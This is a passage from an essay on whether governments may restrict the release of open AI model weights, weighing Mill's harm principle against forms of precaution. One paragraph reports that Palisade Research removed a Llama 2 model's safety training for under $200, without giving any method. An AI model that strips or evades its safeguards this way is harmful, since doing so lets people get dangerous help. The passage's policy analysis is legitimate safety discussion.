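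In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that free-speech protection covered the source code of an encryption program because programmers use code to exchange ideas. This reasoning applies less well to a model's weights, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers, and most people who download them want to run the model. A biology textbook is useful to a poisoner only if he can understand it, while a model can answer his questions and correct his mistakes. It seems best to treat publishing weights partly as speech and partly as supplying a tool. The state should then need good evidence to restrict it, but not the near-certainty it would need to suppress an opinion.

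#### What each standard would permit

A strict reading of Mill's harm principle would allow a developer to release a model unless the release would probably lead to harm. A criminal's later choice to misuse the model doesn't excuse the developer, as Mill's views on receivers of stolen goods show. But for most models nobody can show that harm is probable, so nearly all releases would go ahead. This is a serious weakness when a mistaken release can't be undone.

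Strong precaution would forbid practically every open release of a frontier model. To show that a release was safe, a developer would have to know how strangers might use and modify the model for years afterwards. In 2023, Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, so developers cannot rely on trained refusals. Yet a prohibition would leave the most powerful systems with a few companies and the governments that supervise them, and anyone applying strong precaution would have to consider that danger too. Weak precaution would allow either a restriction or a release, but a lack of proof of danger could not be the only justification for the release.

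The extended harm principle is more useful because it requires the state to identify a particular route to harm. It would permit the state to delay a model's release if testers removed the safeguards, as any user could, and found that the model then gave novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. There would be evidence for the main steps, the harm would be irreversible, and its victims would not have consented. The principle would not permit a delay if the testers found only that the model writes convincing advertisements or passes law exams.

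Regulators should compare a new open model with what people can already get, because blocking it will protect hardly anyone if an equally capable one is available. Since the best open models are only months behind the best public closed ones, a restriction on one developer might soon lose its purpose unless other developers and countries joined it. This is another reason to set an end date. A government that kept renewing a three-month delay without new evidence would be imposing an undeclared ban.

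The lightest restraint may be to change the model instead of withholding it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models did not gain this knowledge even when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such material, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the method might work less well for larger models, which can infer more of the missing information. Where the method works, a developer could publish a model that is much less useful to a poisoner but still useful to nearly everyone else. The extended harm principle would then give the state no grounds to keep the model's other abilities from the public.
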